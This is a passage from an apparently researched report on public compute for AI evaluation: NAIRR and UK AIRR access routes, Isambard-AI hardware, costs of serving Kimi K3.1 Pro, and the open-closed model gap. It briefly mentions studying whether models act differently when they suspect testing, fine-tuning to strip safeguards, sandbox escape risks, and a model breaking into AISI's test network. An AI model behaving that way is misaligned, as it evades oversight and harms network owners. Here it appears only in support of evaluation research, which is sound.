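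The programme has grown quickly. In September 2025, NSF reported that NAIRR had over 400 research teams and educators after 18 months, or about 22 a month. If both figures are roughly right, it added about 500 in the following year, or 42 a month.

Neither total measures how much computing the projects received, so a three-month trial on a few GPUs could count the same as a year of heavy use. The totals also don't separate projects that tested AI models from those that used AI for other research, such as on crops or cancer.

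### Who pays for the computing

The $35 million for the operations center averages $7 million a year. San Diego and TACC will use it to build a single NAIRR portal, coordinate the organizations that provide resources, and train and support users. They will also set up a forum where users can elect representatives and report problems. Separately funded teams already run parts of the pilot, and the center will plan how to take over that work.

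NSF's call for bids ruled out using the award to buy or operate hardware for researchers. The center also can't run competitions to choose new resources. The restriction on buying hardware would seem to cover API tokens for projects too, although the call doesn't mention them.

Federal agencies pay for the public machines through other awards, and companies cover the cost of what they donate. The $35 million therefore isn't directly comparable to the Task Force's $2.6 billion, which would also have paid for resources. Still, $35 million is small by the standards of AI hardware. For example, the University of Utah is getting a supercomputer with 264 H200 GPUs through a $50 million partnership with the state, a family foundation and two companies, according to Atkins and colleagues.

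The NSF Leadership-Class Computing Facility, another separately funded project that TACC leads, may provide more public computing. TACC's director, Dan Stanzione, said that it would provide the infrastructure NAIRR users need for work at scale. The operations center could make such a machine easier to use, but it does not control the machine's size or budget.

### Safety and evaluation in NAIRR's priorities

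NSF said in January 2024 that the resource's pilot would initially support research on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", along with uses of AI in healthcare, the environment and infrastructure.

In an early call for proposals, the NAIRR Pilot asked for research on making models more reliable, easier to interpret and harder to attack, and on ensuring that they "obey safety guarantees". It gave lower priority to projects in healthcare, the environment and education. The pilot therefore favored applicants who wanted to test AI models.

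Several of the original partners also offered help with testing. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, offered its testing platform. IBM offered datasets and benchmarks on safety and trust, and Hugging Face promised 100 computing grants for uses including model evaluation.

This special status did not last long. The 2024 call on Argonne's website lists 13 focus areas, only one of which is about AI safety, reliability, security and privacy. By 2026 there were six areas, and the closest one combined "interpretability, security and trust" with AI methods for scientific discovery. Interpretability, security and trust also make up the last of NAIRR's four goals, and the word "safety" no longer appears in the focus areas or the goals.

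The operations center has a similar emphasis. Its deputy director, Ashley Atkins, said it is aligned with the Genesis Mission, the White House's programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

Evaluators can still apply, since benchmarking remains one of the suggested uses. Atkins and colleagues list eight NAIRR projects connected with Utah, including one on detecting misalignment in language models and one on the accuracy, robustness and bias of compressed models. But evaluators no longer have the priority they had in that early call, so they now compete on more equal terms with projects that use AI for science. This matters most for the newest GPUs, which both groups are likely to want.

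## What does the UK AI Research Resource give researchers?

The UK government paid for both of AIRR's supercomputers, Isambard-AI and Zenith, whereas NAIRR mostly places projects on computers that other organisations already run. NAIRR applicants can ask for donated cloud credits or tokens, but UKRI's routes into AIRR provide only GPU-hours. The UK government lists AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia as AIRR's company partners. All five sell hardware, and none develops a leading closed model.

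### The machines in Bristol and Cambridge

Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol runs, officially launched in July 2025 and cost £225 million. It occupies a room about half the size of a tennis court on the edge of Bristol (Olson, 2026, *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*). It has 5,448 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, the same type that Vista and DeltaAI use in the US. If every chip ran all year, they would supply about 48 million GPU-hours.

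*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that Isambard-AI ranked 15th among the world's supercomputers in November 2026, down from 11th a year earlier. It remains the UK's most powerful public machine.

Cambridge's first AIRR machine, Dawn, had 1,024 Intel GPUs. When the University of Cambridge announced Dawn, it expected AIRR to support "critical work into the potential and safe use of the technology", so AI safety research was one of the original reasons for building the resource. Dawn supported over 350 projects before Zenith replaced it, according to Cambridge University Hospitals.

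Zenith is part of a £36 million upgrade that the government announced in January 2026. The upgrade was meant to make the Cambridge centre six times as powerful, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). In October, UKRI removed Dawn from the Gateway route and added Zenith.

The new machine, Zenith, uses AMD's MI355X chips, so teams that have tuned their software for Nvidia hardware may have to adapt it. The University of Cambridge designed Zenith for scientific simulation as well as AI, so people testing AI models will share it with climate and energy researchers. Isambard-AI is probably the simpler choice for most evaluators.

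The government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) puts the cost of AIRR's first phase at £300 million, while Salmon gives £250 million. UKRI expects total government investment in the Bristol and Cambridge machines to exceed £350 million by 2030.

### The plan to expand twentyfold

In January 2025 the government promised to make AIRR at least 20 times larger by 2030, and it has committed an extra £1 billion to the expansion. Since then it has opened Isambard-AI, which it had planned before the promise, and Zenith, but most of the new capacity does not exist yet.

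The largest planned addition is a £750 million supercomputer, which the Prime Minister announced in June 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led the project at the time. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) has since taken over AIRR. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) sets out the budget:

- £150 million for new types of chip designed for inference
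- £250 million for more specialised hardware
- £350 million for established hardware, the data centre and related infrastructure

DSIT was still looking for a site in the summer of 2026. It planned to open the first phase in early 2028 and the full service in the 2029–30 financial year, so even a one-year delay would probably mean missing the 2030 target. There has been some progress on the chips, with Fractile, OLIX and Lumai winning contracts worth £146.8 million in December, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026).

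The design is promising for people who test open-weight models. DSIT wants the machine to handle large-scale inference and AI agents, which is most of what such tests require, and lists model testing as an intended use. But the machine will not help anyone who needs results in 2027.

### Ways to apply

UKRI has offered four main routes since late 2025. The table combines its guidance with the government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026).

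| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours | Time to use them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Universities, companies and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Open |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized organisations developing AI products | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Open |
| Innovator | Universities, companies and other UK organisations | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | Closed in January 2026 |
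| AI Open Access | Universities, companies and other UK organisations | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Closed in July 2026 |

A university team applying today would have to use Gateway, because Rapid Access is for smaller organisations with a product to develop. One member of the delivery team reviews each Gateway application, and UKRI aims to award computing time every two weeks and give successful applicants access about a month after they apply. If good applications request more hours than are available, UKRI gives priority to people who haven't used AIRR before and may choose some projects by lottery.

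Researchers who have used over 90% of a Gateway project's hours can ask once for 50% more, if the project has enough time left to use them. This would raise the total to 15,000 GPU-hours, enough for eight runs of MLE-bench instead of five. Researchers can also submit several applications, but each must be for a standalone project, and they would lose their priority as new users after the first award.

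The Innovator route was the next step up, and UKRI expected applicants to have already used a Gateway award. If they hadn't, UKRI treated the first month as a trial and withheld the full allocation until the team had shown that its plan worked. The route covered AI research in general, and assessors asked, among other things, whether a project could advance the understanding of AI. An evaluation could have met that condition without any connection to another science.

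The Open Access call offered much larger awards. A project with 1.4 million GPU-hours could keep about 160 chips running for a year. The total budget was 8 million GPU-hours, all on Isambard-AI, which was about a sixth of the machine's yearly capacity. That was enough for five projects of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum size.

The government's *AI open access call* (2026) required academic projects to have a leader at the level of lecturer or above. On Gateway, a research software engineer can lead a project, but leaders need a contract that lasts longer than the project. Open Access also accepted a "substantial relationship" with the organisation.

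Even if both larger routes were open, a team that needed 30,000 GPU-hours would need too many for Gateway and too few for Open Access.

### How the Open Access call chose projects

Applicants to the Open Access call reviewed one another's applications, which UKRI calls distributed peer review. This saves the work of finding outside experts and convening a panel.

Each applicant agreed to review up to five other proposals and had three to four weeks to do so. Reviewers gave each proposal between one and five stars and wrote comments, ideally at least 250 words, which UKRI passed on to the applicant unedited. Reviewers could not use generative AI to prepare their comments. Under the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026), UKRI would reject the application of anyone who missed the deadline or gave consistently low scores without good reasons.

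Applicants who review other proposals might mark down their rivals. UKRI had already addressed this in its guidance for the Innovator route, *AIRR access* (2025), by putting reviewers in different pools from the applicants they assess. The Open Access call also gave each pool its own share of the computing time. An applicant in pool A therefore gains nothing by giving a proposal in pool B a low score, because any hours that proposal loses will go to someone else in pool B.

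The pools can't do much about differences in expertise. The guidance warns reviewers that they may receive proposals from other disciplines, so a fusion physicist could judge a proposal to test language models. With at most about five reviews per proposal, one reviewer who doesn't see the point of the work could greatly affect the outcome.

UKRI then sorted the proposals into three tiers. It allocated hours to the top tier first, and could choose among those proposals by lottery if their requests exceeded the hours available. Any remaining hours went to the middle tier, again with some proposals chosen by lottery. The bottom tier received no hours.

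For example, if a pool had 2 million GPU-hours and its top-tier projects requested 1.5 million in total, they would all get their time and the middle tier would compete for the remaining 500,000. A middle-tier request for 1.4 million would not fit, but one for 100,000 would have a chance. Asking for less therefore seems sensible for a team that isn't confident of reaching the top tier.

The lottery may also help unusual proposals, including evaluations. Reviewers often find it easier to agree on which proposals are poor than on the exact order of the good ones. An evaluation would only have to reach the middle tier and be drawn in the lottery, rather than outrank every project on cancer or fusion. UKRI and BIST still made the final decision.

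### Could an evaluation project qualify?

The Open Access call's six priority areas were engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research, quantum technology and "AI for scientific discovery". The last of these included new algorithms, software tools and ways of using AI in research. The list did not include AI safety or evaluation.

Some evaluations would still fit the priority areas. A team might test whether Kimi K3.1 Pro can reproduce the results of materials science papers and study the mistakes it makes when it plans experiments. The subject would match two of the priority areas, and the team could make a good case that it needed a supercomputer to run the model. A test of whether the same model deceives its users or helps them hack into networks would be much harder to fit. The applicants could argue that scientists need AI they can trust, but the first assessment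 criterion was alignment with the priority areas, and reviewers might not accept such an indirect link.

Applicants also had to show that they had used GPUs before and that their progress depended on getting more of them. This would be difficult for a group that has always tested models through an API. Such a group could first build up a record of GPU use through Gateway, but this adds several months.

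The minimum request of 50,000 GPU-hours is also high for an evaluation. It would cover the GPU time for 27 full runs of MLE-bench. A team could use that much by running a very large open-weight model or comparing many models, but testing a closed model would rarely take that much. The award also included no money for API fees.

Gateway is a better prospect. UKRI asks whether the project is new in some way, what it will produce, and how it supports the government's industrial strategy or other policy priorities. The suggested topics include making AI systems resistant to attack and detecting bias. UKRI describes these as work on developing algorithms rather than testing existing models, but they are only examples. A new test of how reliably open-weight models handle medical questions would have a reasonable chance, especially since the NHS is one of the government's priorities. Running an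 existing benchmark on the latest model might not seem new enough.

The Gateway guidance also mentions benchmarking "algorithms, code, and workflows" before applying for a larger award. In supercomputing, benchmarking usually means measuring how fast a program runs and how much hardware it needs. An evaluation may well require those measurements, but the term may not include testing what a model can do.

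Researchers have used Isambard-AI at least once to check claims about general-purpose models, although these were forecasting models and not chatbots. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a project by researchers at Manchester and University College London, who tested whether models that are supposed to forecast anything, from heartbeats to house prices, work well on financial data. They built over 600 specialised models using data from 94 countries, and these did better than the general ones.

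The project used 50,000 GPU-hours, as much as the smallest Open Access award. The team used those hours to train the specialised models and ran the final comparison on ordinary processors. The project is therefore good evidence that a team can win time on AIRR for a critical test of other people's models when it also builds something of its own, but weaker evidence that a team can win time for testing alone.

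An earlier call would have suited evaluators better. In summer 2025, the government invited university and public-sector researchers to apply for time on Isambard-AI in four areas, including fundamental AI research. It was particularly interested in "embodied AI", such as robots, but the category was broad enough to include studies of how language models behave. Applicants had only a week to respond. The Innovator route was also broad. The 2026 Open Access call kept Innovator's topics but put them under scientific discovery, so the larger awards no longer had a separate category for general AI research. NAIRR's priorities have moved in a similar direction.

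### The cloud pilot and the planned AIRR Cloud

The government has started to add commercial cloud computing to AIRR. Its July 2026 pilot, which excluded universities, would cost about £8 million if all 20 projects received the full £400,000 each. Firms had one week to apply. Officials scored proposals on their benefit to the UK, likely impact, whether they could succeed, and how much difference the support would make. The government planned to hold a ballot if far too many firms applied. The Hartree Centre, a public computing centre, manages the cloud credits and provides software engineers to projects that need them.

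The full service, AIRR Cloud, should be open to academics. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025) named researchers "from academia, public institutions and SMEs" as the intended users. They would access the service through the AIRRPortal, the website they already use to apply for supercomputer time. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2026), a notice to suppliers, again listed UK researchers alongside small firms and public bodies.

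These notices describe a plan, and the government could still restrict who gets access, as the pilot shows it is willing to do. The schedule may also have slipped. DSIT expected a contract to begin on June 23, 2026, but in late July it still described the cloud service as a future addition to AIRR.

The estimated budget is £250 million including VAT, more than Isambard-AI cost. DSIT wants one main supplier to buy capacity from several cloud companies and manage it for users. This could make AIRR considerably more useful for evaluations, because a team could rent machines for a few days when a new model comes out, or choose a type of chip that neither supercomputer has.

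AIRR Cloud could also provide access to closed models, since the large cloud companies sell models such as Claude as well as computing. But both notices are about GPUs, data storage and the software to manage them, and neither mentions paying for models by the token. If AIRR Cloud covers only rented hardware, academics will be able to use it for open-weight models and test environments, but will still need another source of money for closed models. A small change to the contract could help a lot with this, because the supplier will already have agreements with companies that sell the models.

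### Who else has a claim on the machines

Olson reports that about three quarters of Isambard-AI's time goes to academic research and a quarter to companies, mostly small and medium-sized ones. However, the machine is already more than 90% busy, and some other users have a stronger claim to its time than a university team.

One of them is AISI, the government's own evaluator. AISI has priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing in AIRR and the UK's programme for exascale supercomputers, an even larger class of machine, though it may use far less than that. It also has £66 million a year in funding and access to leading models before their release. Among the organisations with a claim on AIRR, AISI therefore has the best access to closed models as well as priority for computing.

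There is a good argument for this arrangement, since AISI may need to test a dangerous ability quickly and publishes many of its methods and tools, which academics can use. It has also set aside over £15 million in grants for outside researchers. But AISI is part of government and works closely with the AI companies, so its tests don't replace independent ones. An academic who wants to check AISI's results could have to wait behind AISI for the same machine.

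Start-ups have a separate route to computing time through Sovereign AI, a government venture fund with up to £500 million. Each company can get up to 1 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* lists Cosine, which makes a coding assistant, and Prima Mente, which uses AI to study biology, among the first recipients.

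This offer was worth about £20 million a year when it opened in March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups*. In June the government doubled the computing available, after more than 200 applications in three months, according to the Sovereign AI fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026).

At the H100 rental price of $2.50 an hour, £20 million would buy about 11 million GPU-hours, more than the Open Access call's budget. Twice that amount would be over two-fifths of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity. The start-up programme's real share is probably lower, since Olson's figure for all companies is a quarter and the government may put a higher price on its GPU-hours. Still, the programme is large enough to affect how much time is left for other users.

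One of the fund's focus areas is "trust & assurance", which would seem to include testing AI systems. A start-up with a new evaluation tool could therefore apply now for up to 1 million GPU-hours, while a university group with the same idea can apply for 10,000. The larger award is not easy to get, because the start-up would have to show that it could grow and was important to the UK, and the fund accepts only a few companies. But for a researcher whose work could support a company, founding one might be the quickest way to get a large allocation.

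Open Access projects have usage quotas, and UKRI and BIST can pause a project to make room for high-priority work or an "urgent national requirement". They promise to give as much notice as possible and to help with rescheduling.

A pause on the public machine is mostly an inconvenience for research on an open-weight model, because the team can keep the same weights and continue later. It is more serious when the study also includes a closed model, which the developer might update or withdraw in the meantime. A team comparing the two would benefit from finishing the closed-model runs in one go and saving the outputs. A pause would then affect only the open-weight runs, which the team can repeat.

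## Can a public supercomputer run a frontier-scale open-weight model?

Isambard-AI has enough GPU memory to run the largest open-weight models, and a Gateway award would be enough to run one for about three weeks. The team itself would have to set up and maintain the model. Developers write most evaluation software for cloud servers, which differ from Isambard-AI in several ways.

### How much memory the model needs

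A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the GPUs that run it. The weights' size depends on the number of parameters and the precision, which is the number of bits per parameter. A model with one trillion parameters takes about 1,000 GB at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter and 500 GB at 4 bits.

Each node of Isambard-AI, run by the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), has four GPUs with 96 GB of memory each, or 384 GB in total, according to BriCS's *How Isambard works*. Three nodes have 1,152 GB, which barely holds the trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter. Four nodes leave 536 GB free, which the model needs as working memory, mostly to store intermediate results for the text it has already processed. A server running hundreds of agents at once has to store these results for every agent's history.

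Kimi K3.1 Pro should be about the same size as its base model, Kimi K3, so it needs five nodes. Kimi K3's files come to 1,560 GB, which is 24 GB more than four nodes can hold. At exactly 4 bits each, K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1,400 GB and fit on four nodes. Part of the difference comes from the 4-bit format, which SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, identifies as MXFP4. It adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the total to about 1,490 GB. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot keeps at higher precision.

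| Model | Weights | Isambard-AI nodes | Memory left over | Running time from 10,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 3 | 152 GB | 833 hours (35 days) |
| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 4 | 536 GB | 625 hours (26 days) |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 500 GB | 2 | 268 GB | 1,250 hours (52 days) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, at the size of Kimi K3's files | 1,560 GB | 5 | 360 GB | 500 hours (21 days) |
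| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 8 bits | 2,800 GB | 8 | 272 GB | 313 hours (13 days) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 16 bits | 5,600 GB | 15 | 160 GB | 167 hours (7 days) |

Moonshot AI's download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has the label "8-bit precision", but the files may not be the 2,800 GB version, because the same label can appear when a file packs two 4-bit weights into each byte. A team can check by adding up the file sizes before it plans a job.

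The 360 GB left over on five nodes can hold more text with Kimi than with many other models. In most models, every layer keeps a record that grows with the text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers, of which 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead. This helps with long agent tasks, in which the history can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens.

The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* gives a larger figure, about 864 GB of memory per node, because it includes CPU memory. Two nodes could hold Kimi by that count, but the model would run much more slowly because a GPU reads its own memory several times faster than the CPU's.

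Five nodes are less than 0.4% of Isambard-AI but over 4% of DeltaAI, the 114-node US machine with the same type of chip, so an American team could have more trouble getting that many at once.

### How much testing an award buys

The number of agent runs that fit into those 500 hours depends on how fast the model generates tokens. BriCS's *Distributed vLLM Inference* reports the speed of GPT-OSS-120B, a much smaller open-weight model from OpenAI. BriCS ran it on one node with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and sent it 512 requests at a time. Each request had 1,024 tokens of input and 1,024 of output. The node generated 17,909 output tokens a second and processed input tokens at the same rate.

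On two nodes, GPT-OSS-120B generated 10,494 tokens a second, 41% fewer than on one. The model fits on a single GPU, so splitting it across nodes only adds communication between them. Kimi can't avoid this communication because it doesn't fit on one node.

Kimi also needs roughly 20 times as much arithmetic per token as GPT-OSS-120B, because it uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, compared with about 5 billion. BriCS's two-node result comes to about 2,600 tokens a second per GPU, counting input and output. At a twentieth of that rate, or 130 tokens a second per GPU, Kimi on 20 GPUs might process about 2,600 tokens a second, or 4.7 billion in 500 hours.

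The table applies this estimate to the TerminalBench example from the cost section, in which an attempt uses 2 million tokens, 90% of them cached input. It compares the result with Moonshot's API price ($2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens).

| | Cache works perfectly | No cache |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to process per attempt | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Attempts from one Gateway award | About 23,600 | About 2,360 |
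| Full runs of 430 attempts | 55 | 5 |
| Moonshot's price per attempt | At least $0.72 | $4.32 |
| Moonshot's price for all the attempts | At least $17,000 | About $10,200 |

The lower price per attempt counts cached input as free, so the real price would be somewhat higher. The throughput estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction. Arithmetic is only one limit on speed, and a team that tuned the software well could do much better than BriCS's simple two-node set-up. It would be sensible to spend a few dozen node-hours measuring Kimi's speed before planning the full study.

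Even the pessimistic figure is enough for a serious evaluation, since five full runs would let a team compare several scaffolds or measure how much the scores vary. But buying the same number of tokens would not be very expensive. The award's GPU-hours would cost $25,000 at the H100 rental price of $2.50 an hour. A university with the money would gain little by renting GPUs to run Kimi itself, because commercial hosts keep their hardware busy with requests from many customers and a single research team can't.

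Caching allows ten times as many attempts. BriCS's example settings for GPT-OSS-120B turn it off to make the server more stable. This makes sense for a speed test with random text, but without caching, an agent that rereads its history at every step would waste most of its computing time reprocessing it.

The team also has to send many requests at once. In the one-node test, each request received about 36 tokens a second, and the total was high because the node served 512 requests together. Testing one task at a time would use GPU-hours at the same rate but produce a small fraction of the tokens. Agents send no requests while they wait for a command to finish, so the team may need to run hundreds in parallel to keep the server busy.

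Cheaper open-weight models are another option. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) lists the combined price of a million input tokens and a million output tokens as $12 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and $0.75 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at off-peak times. For a study that doesn't need the strongest open model, tokens may be so cheap that applying for a supercomputer isn't worth the trouble.

### Job queues and the 24-hour limit

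Isambard-AI users submit jobs to a scheduler called Slurm, which starts each job when enough nodes are free and takes the nodes back when the job ends. A team can't start a model and leave it running for a month, as it could on a rented cloud server.

Ordinary jobs can run for at most 24 hours. BriCS's *Job scheduling* explains that longer jobs would make other users wait and interfere with security updates. A team that wanted to run Kimi for 500 hours would need at least 21 jobs. Each would have to wait for five free nodes, load the weights and give the agents the server's new address. BriCS warns that loading GPT-OSS-120B across two nodes takes several minutes, and Kimi's files are over 20 times as large.

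This is manageable for a list of questions, because the team can stop after any question and continue later. It is harder for long agent tasks such as the 24-hour competitions in MLE-bench, which leave no time to start the model within the same job. The team would have to save the agent's progress, reconnect the agent to a new server partway through, and check that the interruption didn't affect the result.

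BriCS keeps a small pool of nodes for work that can't wait in the queue. A job there can use up to four nodes for eight hours, at one and a half times the normal charge. Four nodes could run a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, but they fall just short of what Kimi needs. The pool is more useful for developing a test on a smaller model.

A job won't start unless the project has enough hours left to cover the full time requested, and unused hours are lost when the project ends. The 10,000 GPU-hours of a Gateway award appear in the BriCS portal as 2,500 node-hours, which BriCS lists as a common source of confusion.

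### Internet access, containers and Arm processors

Isambard-AI's nodes can reach the internet, at least for downloading software. BriCS's tutorial includes a job that installs vLLM from the web, and its user guidance covers how to avoid download limits on Hugging Face, where most developers publish open weights. BriCS also supports using AI coding agents such as Claude on the system. A test environment there could therefore probably send requests to a closed model, or to a closed grader such as the one PaperBench uses.

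The same access is a risk when the test involves hacking, because a hole in the sandbox could affect other users of the shared national machine. BriCS warns that Ray, the program it uses to link several nodes, lets anyone who can connect to it run any code. A team would have to keep the agent's sandbox well separated from the server running the model, and should probably ask BriCS before running any offensive security test.

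Containers cause more trouble. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, and many agent benchmarks provide each task as a container for a program called Docker. Isambard-AI doesn't allow Docker, but users can run Apptainer, which converts Docker containers and doesn't require administrator rights.

The second problem is that the machine's conventional processors are Arm chips. Most servers use x86 chips from Intel or AMD, and software built for those won't run on Arm. Converting the containers doesn't solve this, so a team would have to rebuild them for Arm, which could be a lot of work for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks and might change how some tasks behave. Alternatively, the team could run only the model on Isambard-AI and the sandboxes on an ordinary server at the university, but it would then need a reliable connection between the two.

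Cambridge's Zenith has a different problem: it uses AMD GPUs, and the software for a new model may not work on them soon after release because developers usually write it for Nvidia chips first. Each MI355X has 288 GB of memory, so six could hold Kimi. The main serving programs also work on AMD hardware. CSCS's *vLLM/SGLang on AMD GPUs Tutorial*, from the Swiss national supercomputing centre, explains how to run a model on one or several AMD nodes through Slurm. Intel's GPUs may face the same delay in software support, but they have similar guides. ALCF, Argonne's supercomputing centre, describes how to serve models on them and how to work from a saved copy without contacting Hugging Face.

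### Who does the technical work

BriCS does not install applications for users or help them run their own software. It offers guides and lets the project leader invite engineers from the team's university. A group that has only used APIs would be wise to invite an engineer who has served a large model.

That person would have to decide how to divide the model. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several GPUs, which must constantly exchange results. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs and needs less communication. For Kimi, a reasonable starting point would be to split each layer across the four GPUs in a node and divide the 93 layers among the five nodes, with 18 or 19 on each. BriCS used tensor parallelism across both nodes in its slow two-node test, and it suggests that users try pipeline parallelism and compare.

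New models also need new software. Moonshot gives a single command to start K3.1 Pro with vLLM, but it doesn't handle Slurm or multiple nodes. BriCS notes that very recent models may require the nightly version of vLLM, which changes every day and can have undiscovered bugs.

Universities run large models on their own clusters. *Distributed Inference*, a guide from Harvard's Kempner Institute, covers DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about four times as large, so running it would be a larger job of the same kind.

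### What a local copy allows

Given all this work, a team that only needs the model's answers should probably buy them from Moonshot or another host. A local copy is worth the trouble for studies that an API can't support.

One such study would examine the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. Researchers with access to the weights can record these numbers, look for patterns that accompany a behaviour such as lying, and change the activations to see whether the behaviour changes. They could check, for example, whether the activations differ when a model suspects it is being tested, even if its written answer looks normal. This work is slower than ordinary inference because serving programs like vLLM are designed for speed and normally return only text and token probabilities.

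Another use is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples. An evaluator might do this to test how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards, or whether it has an ability it doesn't show by default. Fine-tuning all of Kimi's weights by the usual method would take around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 45,000 GB. That would require about 117 nodes, and a Gateway award would cover only 21 hours on them. Most academics would instead train a small set of added weights and leave the original weights unchanged, which takes far less memory.

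Local weights also stay the same. BriCS's tutorial loads one exact version of GPT-OSS-120B by its identifier, so anyone can load the same version next year. An API customer has to trust that the host hasn't changed the model or compressed it to save money. Moonshot AI publishes Kimi Vendor Verifier, a tool for checking other companies' versions of its models, and a team could also use it to check its own installation.

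A model with fixed weights can still give different answers to the same prompt. Servers process requests in groups, and the grouping affects tiny rounding errors that can change which word the model picks. To repeat a run exactly, a team would also have to fix the software version, the random seed and the way the server groups requests. This is possible on a machine the team controls, though it slows the model down.

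The last advantage is that nobody can withdraw the model. Simon McIntosh-Smith, the director of BriCS, says in the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* that the need for public computing became clear when people overseas lost access to major commercial models without warning. But the team has to keep its own copy of the results, because Isambard-AI makes no backups and may delete a project's files 30 days after the project ends.

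### Shared copies in the US and Bristol

If ten groups want to study Kimi, it is more efficient for them to share one copy than for each to load its own onto 20 GPUs. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a US project that hosts large open models for many researchers to share for free. Northeastern University developed it with the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA). NSF funded it with a $9 million award, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*.

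NDIF, unusually, gives researchers access to a model's internals as well as its answers. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* describes how researchers can inspect and change a model's internal calculations remotely, without hosting a copy. A researcher writes an experiment in Python, such as recording the activations of layer 40 while the model answers 500 questions, and sends it to NDIF. The servers run it on the shared model and return the results. NDIF's *The Fabric* adds that the system is meant for detailed experiments that other scientists can reproduce.

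Using NDIF removes most of the obstacles described above, including the job queue, the serving software and the need for an engineer. The main limitation is that users depend on NDIF to host the model they want to study. NDIF also suits studies with many short experiments better than those in which agents work for hours and use billions of tokens.

The University of Bristol's supercomputing centre, BriCS, is preparing to launch its own inference service on Isambard-AI, which will provide models directly to a wide range of users. The university has not announced which models the service will offer, what it will cost or whether academics will need an allocation.

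Some of the research behind it comes from Doubleword, a start-up that the government's Sovereign AI fund supports. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reports that Doubleword runs inference on Isambard-AI at 90% to 95% lower cost than other leading providers and starts models 70 times faster. The university doesn't name the providers or the model, so the discount may not apply to Kimi's price. According to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, Doubleword uses Nemotron 3 Super 120B, which is less than a twentieth of Kimi's size.

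The service could still be very useful to evaluators. Running one copy of Kimi on 20 GPUs for a year would use about 175,000 GPU-hours, less than 0.4% of Isambard-AI's capacity. That equals 17 or 18 Gateway awards, but the service could support many more groups because their requests would keep the GPUs busy. If BriCS also promised to keep each version available for a year or two, researchers could repeat one another's tests. But an ordinary inference service returns only text, so people who study activations would still need their own copy of the model or something like NDIF.

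### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A public supercomputer can only run models whose weights are available, so it matters how closely these resemble the closed models most people want to know about. Several groups have measured the gap between open and closed models as the time since closed models reached the best open model's current score. Raschka did this in December 2026 with general benchmark scores.

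The research group Epoch AI has published several estimates. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used its overall index of model ability. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked at hacking and found that the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The list of findings in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also includes a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI has run its own hacking tests, which it describes in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

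| What the group measured | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General ability, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 |
| Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry, October 2026 |
| Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |

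The gap is smallest on general benchmarks, which may overstate the open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train towards a test they can see. An academic using a new test of their own would probably find a gap closer to the private figure.

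AI ability can also change a lot in a few months. The best score on Epoch's furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month delay at that average pace corresponds to a difference of about 36 percentage points. Someone who had tested only models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol would have concluded that AI couldn't break into AISI's Zero Energy network, but GPT-6 Astra later did.

So a success by an open-weight model is more informative about closed models than a failure. If Kimi can complete a task, the best closed models probably can too, but a failure by Kimi is only weak evidence about what Claude Fable 5.2 can do.

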